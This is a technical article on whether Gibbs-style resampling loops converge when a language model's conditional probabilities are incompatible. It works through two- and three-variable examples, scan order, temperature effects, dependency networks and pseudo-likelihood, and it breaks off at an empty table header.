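# Do Gibbs-Style Refinement Loops Converge When a Language Model's Conditionals Are Incompatible?

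## Resampling loops and the joint distribution they assume

A resampling loop repeatedly redraws part of its state from a model's probabilities for that part given the rest. The best-known example is Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to sample from joint distributions over many variables. Stuart Geman and Donald Geman described it in 1984 in a paper on image restoration. More recently, researchers have run the same loop with a language model supplying the probabilities.

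The loop starts with a model's answers to a batch of yes-or-no questions. A program picks one question at random, puts all the other questions and their current answers into a prompt, and has the model answer the chosen question again. The new answer replaces the old one, and the program picks another question. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, ran this loop on batches of up to 64 claims, each of which the model had to mark true or false. One of their examples asks whether Polaris is the brightest star in the sky and whether the North Star is. Both names refer to the same star, so a "yes" to one and a "no" to the other cannot both be right. Resampling either answer with the other in the prompt gives the model a chance to make them agree.

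However, each redraw also changes the prompt for every other question. A new answer about Polaris may shift the answer about Sirius, which may in turn shift the answer about Polaris. For ordinary Gibbs sampling, we know whether this process settles and on what, but that result rests on an assumption that language models do not usually meet.

### The Gibbs sampler

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables together. For two yes-or-no questions it consists of four numbers that add up to one; for 64 questions it consists of about 18 billion billion. A full conditional is the distribution of one variable given the current values of all the others, for instance the chance of a "yes" about Polaris when the answer about the North Star is "yes". Anyone who holds the joint distribution can compute all the full conditionals from it. Gibbs sampling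 is useful in the opposite situation, where the joint distribution is too large to write down but each full conditional is easy to sample:

1. Start with any values for all the variables.
2. Pick one variable.
3. Draw a new value for it from its full conditional, given the current values of the others.
4. Leave the others as they are, and go back to step 2.

The rule used in step 2 is called the scan order. It may be a fixed cycle through the questions in order or a new random choice each time.

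The procedure is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Here the state is the whole list of current answers. A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that one more step leaves unchanged. For example, if every order of a pack of cards is equally likely, every order is still equally likely after another shuffle. A resampling loop can settle into a stationary distribution. Its answers keep changing while the program runs, but the share of time it spends on each combination of answers becomes steady.

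A short argument shows that the joint distribution is stationary for a Gibbs sampler. Suppose the current state follows the joint distribution p. Write *a* for the variable about to change and *r* for all the rest. By the definition of a conditional,

p(a, r) = p(r) · p(a | r).

The redraw leaves *r* unchanged, so *r* still follows p(r). The new value of *a* comes from p(a | r), so the new state follows p(r) · p(a | r) = p(a, r). The same holds whichever variable the program picks, so p is stationary under every scan order.

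### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

The argument needs every conditional to come from the same p. Muré (2017), in *Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions*, calls a family of conditionals compatible if some joint distribution agrees with them all, and incompatible otherwise. One can still run the loop on conditionals that may be incompatible, and statisticians then call it a pseudo-Gibbs sampler.

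Muré remarks that incompatible conditionals are easy to produce, and one of his examples needs only two variables. The conditional of *x* depends on *y*, but the conditional of *y* does not depend on *x*. No joint distribution has both conditionals, because dependence between two variables in a joint distribution is symmetric. A language model would show the same fault if its answer about Polaris changed with the North Star answer in the prompt, but its answer about the North Star did not change with the Polaris answer in the prompt.

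Counting free parameters suggests that incompatibility is the normal case. A joint distribution over n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ − 1 free parameters. Each full conditional needs one for every setting of the other n − 1 variables, so the n conditionals together need n · 2ⁿ⁻¹. With 64 variables, that is about 32 times as many as the joint distribution has. Conditionals chosen without regard to one another will therefore almost never fit a single joint distribution. The same is true of conditionals learned with a separate regression for each variable, as in a dependency network, because nothing in the training makes the regressions consistent with one another.

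A single language model might seem to escape the problem, since one set of weights does define a joint distribution over text. But it defines that distribution from left to right. To redraw the Polaris answer, the program puts the Polaris question last in the prompt; to redraw the North Star answer, it puts that question last. The two prompts are different texts, and each ordering of the questions has its own joint distribution over the answers. Choi and colleagues worked out two conditions that would together make the difference harmless:

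- The probability that the model gives to the text of the prompt itself (the other questions with their current answers, followed by the question to be redrawn) does not depend on the order in which the prompt lists those other questions.
- The probability that the model gives to a complete set of answers, averaged over the order of the earlier questions, does not depend on which question comes last.

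Under these conditions, the loop would sample from the same distribution as a single pass through the questions in random order. Choi and colleagues point out that the conditions generally do not hold, so the two distributions differ.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse almost the same loop but build the needed agreement into their definitions. Their "chain rule" requires a pair of answers to have the same probability whichever question is answered first, when the first answer is included in the prompt for the second. Under this rule the loop is a true Gibbs sampler, and they prove that it converges to a distribution favouring sets of answers with high joint probability. They accept the rule as a first approximation for prompted models and leave bounding the error as an open problem. They also argue that the algorithm remains meaningful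 when the rule holds only roughly. That seems right for convergence, for a reason given below, but their proof of what the loop converges to relies on the rule.

There is some evidence that language models' predictions break rules of this kind. If a forecaster's predictions all come from one joint distribution over a series of interchangeable observations, its current forecast must equal its forecast after the next observation, averaged over what that observation might be. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models violate it in controlled, synthetic tasks where the model learns from examples in its prompt. These findings make compatibility a poor default assumption, but the tasks are quite different from a batch of factual questions, and the findings don't measure how incompatible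 the conditionals in a particular loop are.

### Four questions about convergence

"Does it converge?" runs together several things that can come apart in the same loop:

- Does a stationary distribution exist, and is there only one?
- Does the result depend on the scan order or on the starting values?
- How long does the loop take to get there?
- Is the result the distribution anyone wanted?

If every conditional gives every value a probability above zero, a random-scan loop on a finite state space has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any start. This condition, called positivity, allows a model to give "no" a chance of one in a thousand but not to rule it out. The result holds whether or not the conditionals are compatible.

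The reason is that the loop can go from any state (a complete set of answers) to any other in n steps, with a probability of at least some fixed ε above zero. A random scan has some chance of picking each of the n variables exactly once in those steps, and by positivity each redraw has some chance of producing the value the target state requires. If there are N states, then after n steps a share Nε of the probability is spread evenly over all of them, regardless of where the loop began. Every further n steps multiply the remaining influence of the starting state by at most 1 − Nε, so it shrinks towards zero. This argument doesn't require the conditionals to be compatible. A language model that samples from its full output distribution meets the positivity condition, because its last step turns scores into probabilities that are all above zero.

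Incompatibility therefore affects what the loop converges to more than whether it converges. If the conditionals are compatible, the limit is the joint distribution they came from. The loop still has a limit when they are incompatible, but the conditionals of that limit cannot all match the ones the program sampled from.

Muré notes that the scan order affects only the speed of convergence when the conditionals are compatible, but that each order may lead to a different distribution when they are incompatible. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, describe what happens under a fixed cycle. Each redraw keeps the distribution of the untouched variables and replaces the conditional of the remaining one, as in the argument for the Gibbs sampler. If the conditionals are incompatible, the next redraw partly undoes the match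 that the last one made. The loop eventually cycles through n distributions, one for each position in the cycle, so stopping after question 5 gives a sample from a different distribution than stopping after question 6. Averages over a long run still converge to the average of the n distributions. The starting values make no difference in the long run under either scan order, provided positivity holds.

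The existence result tells us almost nothing about how long the loop takes to converge. This is measured by the mixing time, the number of steps until the loop's distribution is close to its stationary one from any start, like the number of shuffles a new pack of cards needs before its order is close to random. The argument above does give a bound on the mixing time, but it is too loose to be useful. With 64 variables, the chance that 64 random picks hit each variable exactly once is about 3 in 10²⁷, even before accounting for the values drawn. Real loops may be far faster than the bound implies, or they may not. Qiu and colleagues warn that mixing can slow down when the user sharpens the model's probabilities to favour likely answers, since the loop may then stay near one set of answers and rarely visit others. Scan order affects speed even when the conditionals are compatible. Researchers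 had conjectured that the mixing times of random and fixed scans differ by no more than a logarithmic factor. *Scan Order in Gibbs Sampling* (He, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample and proves that under mild conditions the gap is at most polynomial.

That leaves the question of whether the limit is worth having. The target of a loop is the distribution that its user intends to sample, and for incompatible conditionals no general theorem makes the limit equal to it. What one can write down is an equation for the limit. Under a random scan, the stationary distribution π satisfies

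π(x) = average over all variables *i* of π(rest of x without *i*) · qᵢ(value of *i* | rest),

where qᵢ is the conditional that the program uses for variable *i*. Each term is what π would become if the program redrew that one variable, so π is a balance of n different pulls. Muré proves that when this equation has only one solution, that solution is the "optimal compromise" between the conditionals, in the sense that it has the smallest total squared misfit.

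The result is weaker than its name suggests. Muré minimises only over distributions whose marginals (the probabilities left after dropping one variable) already satisfy a balance condition of the same kind, and within that class the result follows from the fact that an average minimises squared distance. He gives a two-variable example in which a distribution outside the class has a smaller misfit. He rejects that distribution because it reduces the misfit by making the awkward combinations of values rarer. His objection is reasonable, but it means the optimality depends on a choice about what to hold fixed.

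Choi and colleagues take a more practical view and treat the limit as the distribution to sample from. They hypothesize that a model's conditionals reflect its knowledge more faithfully than any single pass of generation does. This claim is empirical, so only experiments can support it.

Incompatibility also affects how the loop moves between states. A Gibbs sampler with a random scan has detailed balance, meaning that in the long run each move between two states is as frequent as its reverse. Under a random scan with positive conditionals, this holds only if the conditionals are compatible, because summing the balance equation for two states that differ in one variable over that variable's possible values shows that the program's conditional equals π's own. If the conditionals are incompatible, the loop must go round some circuits of states more often in one direction than in the other,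 even after it has reached its stationary distribution.

Ordinary design choices can break the assumptions that guarantee a single limit. Many sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, which puts zeros into the conditionals and can split the states into regions that the loop cannot leave, each with its own stationary distribution. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, gives every other answer probability zero, so the loop may stop at a point that depends on where it started or cycle forever. Some loops, such as the "simple bootstrap" that Qiu and colleagues discuss, add each new answer to a history instead of replacing an old one. If the history has no length limit, the set of possible states is infinite. An infinite state space can prevent convergence even without a history. Muré describes a standard statistical model in which every conditional is a proper distribution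 but no joint distribution exists for the loop to converge to.

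## Two yes-or-no answers worked by hand

A loop over two yes-or-no questions has only four states, few enough to solve exactly. Call the answers A and B, write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and suppose that a model gives these probabilities:

- P(A=1 | B=1) = 0.9 and P(A=1 | B=0) = 0.1
- P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.6 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.2

The numbers are made up, but A could be the answer about Polaris and B the answer about the North Star. With the North Star answer in the prompt, the model nearly always gives a matching answer about Polaris. The answers match less often in the other direction. After a "yes" about Polaris, the model still answers "no" about the North Star four times in ten.

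### A test for compatibility

If some joint distribution had these conditionals, they would determine the ratios between its four probabilities. We write each state as (A, B) and give (0,0) a weight of 1. When B is 0, the odds of A being 1 are 0.1 to 0.9, so (1,0) must have a weight of 1/9. When A is 1, the odds of B being 1 are 0.6 to 0.4, so (1,1) must have a weight of 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6.

The other route from (0,0) to (1,1) changes B first. When A is 0, the odds on B being 1 are 0.2 to 0.8, so (0,1) has a weight of 1/4. When B is 1, the odds on A being 1 are 9 to 1, so (1,1) has a weight of 9/4. The two routes give (1,1) weights that differ by a factor of 13.5, so no joint distribution can have both sets of conditionals.

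The usual form of this test compares odds ratios. The odds ratio for A is the odds on A=1 when B is 1, divided by the odds on A=1 when B is 0:

(0.9/0.1) / (0.1/0.9) = 81.

The odds ratio for B is

(0.6/0.4) / (0.2/0.8) = 6.

If both conditionals come from the same joint distribution p, their odds ratios both equal p(1,1)·p(0,0) / (p(1,0)·p(0,1)), so compatible conditionals must have the same odds ratio. When all the probabilities are above zero, equal odds ratios are also sufficient. If we start with a weight for (0,0) and use the conditionals to find the other weights, (1,1) gets the same weight whether we go through (1,0) or (0,1). Dividing the four weights by their total then gives the joint distribution.

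For variables with more than two values, Arnold and Press described a more general test in 1989. It divides each conditional probability of A given B by the matching conditional probability of B given A. If a joint distribution exists, each ratio equals P(A)/P(B), so every entry in the table of ratios must be the product of a row factor and a column factor. Zeros leave gaps in this table. Song, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Compatibility of Finite Discrete Conditional Distributions*, handle the gaps by rearranging the rows and columns into separate blocks, then checking whether positive numbers can fill the gaps in each block so that it factors in the same way.

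### Where the loop settles

Let *a* be the long-run chance that A is 1 and *b* the long-run chance that B is 1. Redrawing A makes its chance of being 1 equal to 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b), and redrawing B makes its chance equal to 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a). Once the loop has settled, neither redraw changes these chances, so

a = 0.1 + 0.8b and b = 0.2 + 0.4a.

The solution is a = 13/34, or about 0.382, and b = 6/17, or about 0.353.

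These two numbers do not determine the joint distribution, which also depends on when the program stops. If it stops just after redrawing A, the probability of each state is the probability of the current B times the conditional probability of A given that B. If it stops just after redrawing B, the probability is that of the current A times the conditional probability of B given that A. Under a random scan that picks each question half the time, the last redraw is equally likely to be of A or B, so the limit is the average of these two distributions.

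| State (A, B) | Just after redrawing A | Just after redrawing B | Equal random scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.318 | 0.229 | 0.274 |
| (1,0) | 0.065 | 0.153 | 0.109 |
| (0,1) | 0.035 | 0.124 | 0.079 |
| (0,0) | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Answers agree | 90.0% | 72.4% | 81.2% |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 6 | 17 |

In every column, A is 1 with probability 0.382 and B is 1 with probability 0.353. A joint distribution over two yes-or-no answers has three free parameters. Two are the chances of a "yes" to each question, and the third is how strongly the answers depend on each other. Only the third changes with the scan. Kuo and Wang (2019), in *Pseudo-Gibbs sampler for discrete conditional distributions*, prove that the two fixed-cycle limits share both marginals for any two variables with finitely many values and positive conditionals. They also show that the two limits together have as many free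 parameters as the original conditionals. Here there are four, the two shared marginals and the two odds ratios.

The correct answer to both questions is "no", since Sirius is the brightest star in the night sky. The Polaris answer is right 61.8% of the time and the North Star answer 64.7% of the time, whichever scan the program uses, so a benchmark that marked each answer separately would show no difference between the scans. Stopping after A does make the answers agree far more often, and it raises the chance that both are right from 49.4% to 58.2%.

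Gelman's *Iterative imputation and incoherent Gibbs sampling* gives a similar example with two continuous variables. The program draws *x* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, ignoring *y*, and then draws *y* from a normal distribution with mean *x* and variance 1. The two have a covariance of 1 just after a draw of *y* and are independent just after a draw of *x*. In both cases *x* has variance 1 and *y* has variance 2, so again only the dependence changes.

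The better stopping point depends on which conditional the user trusts more. Bowater (2020), in *Integrated organic inference (IOI)*, notes that the limit of a fixed cycle keeps the last conditional exactly. Stopping after A preserves the 0.9 and 0.1 but changes P(B=1 | A=1) from 0.6 to 0.83. The random scan preserves neither conditional. In its limit, P(A=1 | B=1) is 0.775 instead of 0.9, and P(B=1 | A=1) is 0.715 instead of 0.6. Bowater considers a random scan a good general choice, but says the exact match may be a reason to prefer a fixed cycle in some applications.

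The random-scan limit is also the "optimal compromise" in Muré's sense. With two yes-or-no answers, all the distributions he allows have the same two marginals, so they lie on a line. The two fixed-cycle limits are points on that line, and the random-scan limit is their midpoint, which has the smallest total squared distance to both. In Muré's own yes-or-no example, one conditional rules out a first answer of 0 when the second is 0. The random-scan loop still has both answers at 0 for 10% of the time, because redrawing the second answer can lead there.

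We can also detect incompatibility without seeing the model's probabilities by comparing stopping points. Kuo and Wang (2024), in *The Gibbs Sampler Revisited from the Perspective of Conditional Modeling*, state that two conditionals are compatible exactly when both update orders lead to the same limit. With two yes-or-no answers, we only need to record how often they agree after redrawing A and how often they agree after redrawing B. If the two rates differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the conditionals are incompatible.

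The loop converges quickly. Any initial error in *a* or *b* shrinks by a factor of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 each full cycle of two redraws, so a hundredfold reduction takes about eight redraws. A random scan needs about nineteen, because it sometimes picks the same question twice in a row and the repeat makes no progress.

Even when the conditionals are compatible, a fixed cycle can be faster or slower than a random scan, depending on the model and the order. He et al. describe a model with n yes-or-no variables in which each variable can be true only if the one before it is true, and is almost certain to be true in that case. Redrawing the variables in that order mixes in about n steps, whereas a random scan or the reverse order takes about n². They also cite a model in which a random scan takes about n steps and every fixed cycle takes about n³.

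### What changes with three questions

With three or more questions, the scan order can also change how often the model answers "yes" to a single question. Suppose A is a coin flip regardless of the other answers, B copies A with probability 0.9, and C has a 0.9 probability of correctly reporting whether A and B currently agree.

If the program redraws the answers in the order A, B, C, it has just redrawn B from the new A when it redraws C. A and B then agree 90% of the time, so C, the answer to "do they agree?", is "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In the order A, C, B, the program redraws C while B still depends on the old A. The new A agrees with B only half the time, so C is "yes" 50% of the time. Under an equal random scan, A and B agree 70% of the time and C is "yes" 66% of the time. The conditionals are the same in all three loops, and only the update order differs.

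Starting the cycle at a different question doesn't change these percentages. The order B, C, A is the same cycle as A, B, C, and C's answer changes only when the program redraws C. Kuo and Wang prove this in general. With d variables there are d! fixed orders and up to d! different limits, which fall into (d − 1)! groups, one for each cycle. Only limits in the same group are guaranteed to share all their one-variable marginals. Three questions give two groups, and ten give 362,880.

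No one could compare that many cycles. Bowater suggests instead trying a reasonable number of very different orders. If their limits differ only slightly, that is some reassurance that the conditionals are close to compatible. The check is sensible, but an untried order could still have a very different limit.

### Redrawing both answers at once

A program can save time with a parallel update, which redraws A and B simultaneously, each from the other's old value. The equations for *a* and *b* stay the same, so A is still "yes" 38.2% of the time and B 35.3%, but the two answers become independent.

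To see why, suppose that the old A and the old B are independent. The new A depends only on the old B, and the new B depends only on the old A, so the new answers are independent as well. The product of the two marginals is therefore stationary. Since every conditional is positive, one parallel update can reach any state from any other, so there is no other stationary distribution. The answers agree with probability

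0.382 × 0.353 + 0.618 × 0.647 = 53.5%,

compared with at least 72.4% when the program redraws them one at a time.

The program is in effect running two separate loops. In one, the first B determines the second A, which determines the third B, and so on. The other starts with the first A. The two never affect each other, and at every step the program reports one answer from each.

Parallel updating causes errors even when the conditionals are compatible. If each answer is yes with probability 0.9 when the other is yes and 0.1 when the other is no, both odds ratios are 81, so a joint distribution exists. In that distribution the answers agree 90% of the time. Redrawing one answer at a time converges to it, but parallel updates converge to two independent fair coin flips, which agree only 50% of the time.

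With more than two variables, the limit of parallel updates is usually not an exact product, because several new values may depend on the same old one. The program still draws each new value without using the other new values, so it can combine values that don't fit together. A language model that fills in several tokens at once can do the same.

### Circulation between states

It takes only a few lines to prove that a random-scan loop with positive conditionals has detailed balance only if they are compatible. Take two states that differ only in A, say (a, b) and (a′, b), where the letters now stand for particular answers. Let π be the stationary distribution and q the model's conditional. The program picks A half the time, so detailed balance requires

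π(a, b) · ½ · q(a′ | b) = π(a′, b) · ½ · q(a | b).

Now add up both sides over all possible values of a′. On the left, the probabilities q(a′ | b) sum to one. On the right, the probabilities π(a′, b) sum to the marginal π(b). What remains, after cancelling the halves, is

π(a, b) = π(b) · q(a | b).

Positivity means π(b) is not zero, so q(a | b) is π's conditional for A given B. The same argument applies to B. Detailed balance therefore implies that π is a joint distribution with both of the model's conditionals, so they are compatible. The proof for more variables is the same, with *b* standing for all the other answers.

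Conversely, if the conditionals come from a joint distribution p, then π = p, and both sides of the first equation equal ½ · p(b) · p(a | b) · p(a′ | b).

In the main example, the loop moves from (0,1) to (1,1) on 3.57% of steps and back again on 1.37%. The difference is about 0.022 per step, and the same surplus appears on every side of the square:

(0,1) → (1,1) → (1,0) → (0,0) → (0,1).

Over a long run, the loop completes one more circuit in this direction than in the other about every 45 steps, because A follows B more closely than B follows A. When the answers disagree, the program usually restores agreement by changing A, and it usually separates them again by changing B.

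The size of the imbalance is related to the compatibility test. Multiplying the four conditional probabilities along the circuit gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0648, and doing the same in the opposite direction gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0048. The first product is 13.5 times the second, the same factor by which the odds ratios differ. This check needs only a model's probabilities at four states, so one can apply it to a real model without running the loop.

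Circulation is evidence of incompatibility only under a random scan. Under a fixed cycle, the update order can itself cause circulation, and as He and colleagues point out, such a cycle is not reversible even for an ordinary Gibbs sampler.

### Temperature and greedy choice

Users of language models often sharpen or flatten the probabilities before sampling. For a one-token answer, this amounts to raising each conditional probability to a power β and rescaling the results to sum to one. The temperature is 1/β, so a low temperature means a high β.

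Compatible conditionals stay compatible under this change. If they come from a joint distribution p, the new ones come from the distribution proportional to p raised to the power β. If they are incompatible, the mismatch remains but changes in size, because raising probabilities to the power β multiplies every log odds by β, and therefore the gap between the two log odds ratios too. In the main example that gap is ln 81 − ln 6 = ln 13.5, or about 2.60. At a temperature of 0.5, β is 2 and the gap doubles to 5.21. At very high temperatures the gap approaches zero, because every conditional probability approaches 1/2.

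A larger gap doesn't necessarily make the scan order matter more in practice. At a temperature of 0.5, the answers agree 98.8% of the time just after redrawing A and 89.6% just after redrawing B. The difference is about 9 percentage points, compared with nearly 18 under the original probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes agreement so common that the two rates have less room to differ.

Sharpening has other effects that a user might mind more. It lowers the chance of a "yes" about Polaris from 38% to 18%, although no conditional changes its preferred answer. It also slows the loop, so that each full cycle leaves 62% of the initial error instead of 32%, in line with the warning from Qiu and colleagues that sharpening can slow mixing.

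Greedy choice is the extreme case, in which the program always takes the more probable answer. In the main example, each redrawn answer then copies the other, so the loop reaches (0,0) or (1,1) and stays there. If it starts at (1,0), redrawing A first leads to two "no" answers and redrawing B first leads to two "yes" answers.

A different pair of conditionals makes greedy choice cycle forever. Let A match B with probability 0.9, as before, but let B be the opposite of A with probability 0.9. A debate between an agreeable participant and a contrarian would have roughly this form. The odds ratios are 81 and 1/81. Under greedy choice in a fixed order, A copies B, then B switches to the opposite of A, then A copies B again, and the loop goes through

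(0,0) → (0,1) → (1,1) → (1,0) → (0,0).

It returns to its starting point after four updates and never stops.

Leaving ties aside, a greedy loop that changes one answer at a time cannot cycle if the conditionals are compatible. Each change raises the joint probability of the whole state, so the loop can never return to a state it has left. If such a loop cycles, the conditionals must therefore be incompatible. Stopping does not prove that they are compatible, since the loop in the main example stops even though its conditionals are incompatible. Parallel greedy updates can cycle even with compatible conditionals. For example, two answers that each copy the other will swap values forever if they start out different.

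If the program samples instead of choosing greedily, the loop with the contrarian B does converge. The answers agree 90% of the time just after a redraw of A and 10% of the time just after a redraw of B. An equal random scan averages these into the uniform distribution, with each of the four states at 25%. Two unrelated coin flips would have the same limit, even though each answer in the loop depends strongly on the other. Someone who looked only at the final answers from many runs would conclude that the model was answering at random. The difference is visible only in the sequence of states, which makes about one net trip round the circuit every ten steps, whereas coin flips would favour neither direction.

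## Dependency networks learned one variable at a time

Statisticians were running loops on incompatible conditionals long before anyone tried it with a language model. Learning a joint distribution directly takes a lot of computation when there are many dependencies, so Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization*, learned a separate predictor for each variable, with all the other variables as possible inputs. Each predictor could be a decision tree, a logistic regression or a neural network, and different variables could have different kinds. They called this collection of conditionals a dependency network.

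Predictors learned one variable at a time are usually incompatible. For example, the program may discard x₂ as an input when it learns to predict x₁ but keep x₁ when it learns to predict x₂. Heckerman and colleagues accepted this and defined a dependency network's joint distribution as the one the resampling loop converges to when it redraws the variables in a fixed order.

This definition works because the loop has exactly one limit when the conditionals are positive and each variable has finitely many values. Heckerman and colleagues proved this by noticing that the standard proof for Gibbs sampling does not assume the conditionals are compatible. They named the procedure the "pseudo-Gibbs sampler".

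They found it disturbing that the joint distribution is likely to contradict many of the conditionals that produced it, and that it depends on the order of the redraws. Both problems also appear in the two-answer example. The loop's limiting distribution can also contain dependencies that none of the predictors has. In a small experiment, they chose random conditionals for three variables, with x₁ and x₃ each depending only on x₂. In every run, x₁ and x₃ were dependent given x₂ in the limiting distribution.

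### The argument from large samples

Heckerman and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic, because all the predictors learn from the same data. If the data come from one joint distribution and each predictor is flexible enough to approximate its true conditional, then with many samples every predictor will be close to that conditional, and the predictors will be "almost" consistent with one another. For instance, if the program finds that x₂ depends on x₁ but not the reverse, the two must be nearly independent, since with real dependence each would have helped to predict the other.

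However, the loop might amplify small errors in the predictors, so almost correct predictors need not produce an almost correct joint distribution. Heckerman and colleagues tested this on survey answers about college plans (Sewall/Shah) and careers in mathematics (WAM), images of handwritten digits, and television viewing records (Nielsen). They compared dependency networks with Bayesian networks, which avoid incompatibility by ordering the variables and letting each depend only on earlier ones. The score is the number of bits per variable needed to encode new cases, so lower is better. The baseline treats all the variables as independent.

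| Dataset | Variables | Training cases | Bayesian network | Dependency network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewall/Shah | 5 | 9,286 | 1.274 | 1.277 | 1.382 |
| WAM | 6 | 790 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.930 |
| Digit 2 | 64 | 700 | 0.542 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
| Digit 6 | 64 | 700 | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.752 |
| Nielsen | 203 | 1,637 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.231 |

The dependency network did slightly worse than the Bayesian network every time, with an advantage over the baseline that was 2% to 16% smaller. Heckerman and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of parameters, which makes the estimates noisier. They describe the worst result, on the digit 2, as a probability only 3% lower than the Bayesian network's, but that 3% is per variable because the score is. Over the 64 variables of an image, the gap adds up to about 2.7 bits, so the dependency network gives a whole image about a sixth of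 the probability that the Bayesian network does.

The experiments also tested the loop under favourable conditions, because it seems to have mixed quickly on these data. The program discarded only the first ten iterations of each run, yet the scores varied by less than 0.1% across ten runs from different random starts. To get a joint probability, the program worked out the probability of one variable at a time, with the earlier ones held fixed, and multiplied the results. When the conditionals are incompatible, this can give a different answer from reading the joint probability off a single long run.

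In *Mean Field Inference in Dependency Networks*, Lowd and Shamaei (2011) later compared dependency networks with Bayesian networks on 12 datasets with 16 to 910 variables. Dependency networks gave significantly better joint probabilities on three datasets, and Bayesian networks did on four. The results were more lopsided when they fixed some of the variables and ran a sampling loop in each network to predict the others. With 90% of the variables known, the dependency network was more accurate on 11 of the 12 datasets, but with 20% or 30% known it was more accurate on only one. Many of the differences were very small. Lowd and Shamaei attribute the pattern to the fact that each predictor in a dependency network is trained with all the other variables known.

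### Pseudo-likelihood

An older method, which Julian Besag introduced in 1975, also learns from full conditionals but derives them all from one joint distribution. It suits models that give each state x a weight w(x) and define its probability as w(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the sum of all the weights. Standard maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the parameters that make the data most probable. It has to compute Z for every parameter setting it considers, which is impractical when there are many variables.

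Besag replaced the joint probability with the pseudo-likelihood, the product of the full conditionals:

PL(x) = p(x₁ | rest) · p(x₂ | rest) · … · p(xₙ | rest).

Each factor compares the state only with those that differ from it in one variable:

p(xᵢ | rest) = [w(x)/Z] / [sum of w(x′)/Z] = w(x) / [sum of w(x′)],

where x′ runs over the states that agree with x everywhere except perhaps at variable i. Z cancels, and for a yes-or-no variable the remaining sum has two terms. Some of the score-based loops discussed later use the logarithm of this product under the name "mutual predictability".

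The pseudo-likelihood can differ greatly from the probability it replaces. If two fair coins always match, the state "both heads" has a probability of 1/2 but a pseudo-likelihood of 1, because each coin's result is certain given the other's.

Maximising it can still recover the right model. Mozeika, Dikmen and Piili (2014), in *Consistent inference of a general model using the pseudo-likelihood method*, prove that the estimated parameters converge to the true ones as the number of samples grows. Earlier proofs covered narrower classes of model. The argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

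KL(p‖q) = average under p of log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the average log pseudo-likelihood of the true parameters exceeds that of any others by a sum of KL divergences, so no other parameters can do better.

The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from some member of the model family, and that different parameters give different conditionals. It also requires technical conditions, such as continuity and a bounded range of parameters. It gives no rate of convergence.

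It also assumes that every setting of the parameters defines a joint distribution. The conditionals are then compatible by construction, even when they are badly wrong. The predictors in a dependency network are learned separately, so their compatibility isn't guaranteed. In a common model for yes-or-no variables, a single number Jᵢⱼ determines both how much xⱼ raises the log odds of xᵢ and how much xᵢ raises the log odds of xⱼ. Separate logistic regressions estimate this number twice, and they are compatible only if the two estimates agree for every pair. In the Polaris example, the two estimates would be ln 81 ≈ 4.4 and ln 6 ≈ 1.8.

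Another approach is to fit the predictors freely and combine them into a joint distribution afterwards. *Closed-Form Learning of Markov Networks from Dependency Networks* (Lowd, 2012) does this by multiplying ratios of conditionals along a path from a reference state to every other state, as in the compatibility test for two answers. When the conditionals are incompatible and different paths give different results, Lowd averages over several paths. With decision trees as predictors, the combined model was often more accurate than the dependency network it came from. The loop's limit is therefore only one way to reconcile incompatible conditionals, and not always the most accurate.

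### A bound on where the loop settles

The large-sample argument of Heckerman and colleagues was informal. Takabatake and Akaho make part of it precise by describing the loop geometrically. Let θᵢ be the program's conditional for variable i, and let E(θᵢ) be the set of all joint distributions that have this conditional. They prove that redrawing variable i moves the current distribution p to the member of E(θᵢ) with the smallest KL divergence from p. Each redraw is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. The sets E(θᵢ) share a point exactly when the conditionals are compatible, and in that case the projections lead to it.

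To measure how far the limit is from a given distribution, they define the full conditional divergence:

FC(p‖q) = Σ cᵢ · average under p of log [p(xᵢ | rest) / q(xᵢ | rest)],

where cᵢ is the chance that a random scan picks variable i. It compares two distributions only through their full conditionals. When all the cᵢ are equal and p is the distribution of the data, choosing q to minimise it is the same as maximising pseudo-likelihood.

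Their main theorem holds for any distribution p and for the stationary distribution π of a random scan:

FC(p‖π) ≤ Σ cᵢ KL(p‖E(θᵢ)).

Each term on the right is the average under p of log [p(xᵢ | rest)/θᵢ(xᵢ | rest)], which is the prediction error of one predictor. If p is the true distribution, training is meant to reduce this error.

To prove this, let πᵢ be the distribution obtained from π by redrawing variable i. The right side minus the left side is the average under p of −Σ cᵢ log [πᵢ(x)/π(x)]. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the difference is at least the average under p of −log [Σ cᵢ πᵢ(x)/π(x)]. Because π is stationary, Σ cᵢ πᵢ(x) equals π(x), so this last logarithm is zero and the right side is at least as large as the left.

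The bound holds for any distribution p, including one that puts all its probability on a single state. With equal cᵢ, it therefore implies that every state has at least as high a pseudo-likelihood under the limit's conditionals as under the program's, so incompatibility adds no error by this measure. In the Polaris example, the pseudo-likelihood of two "yes" answers is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under the model's conditionals and 0.775 × 0.715 ≈ 0.55 under the limit's.

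Takabatake and Akaho checked how tight the bound is on simulated data with 12 yes-or-no variables, few enough to compute π exactly. Two datasets came from an Ising model, in which neighbouring variables on a grid influence each other, and two from a Bayesian network. In the table, p is the distribution of the training data, and the values use natural logarithms.

| Source of data | Samples | FC(p‖π) | Bound |
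|---|---|---|---|
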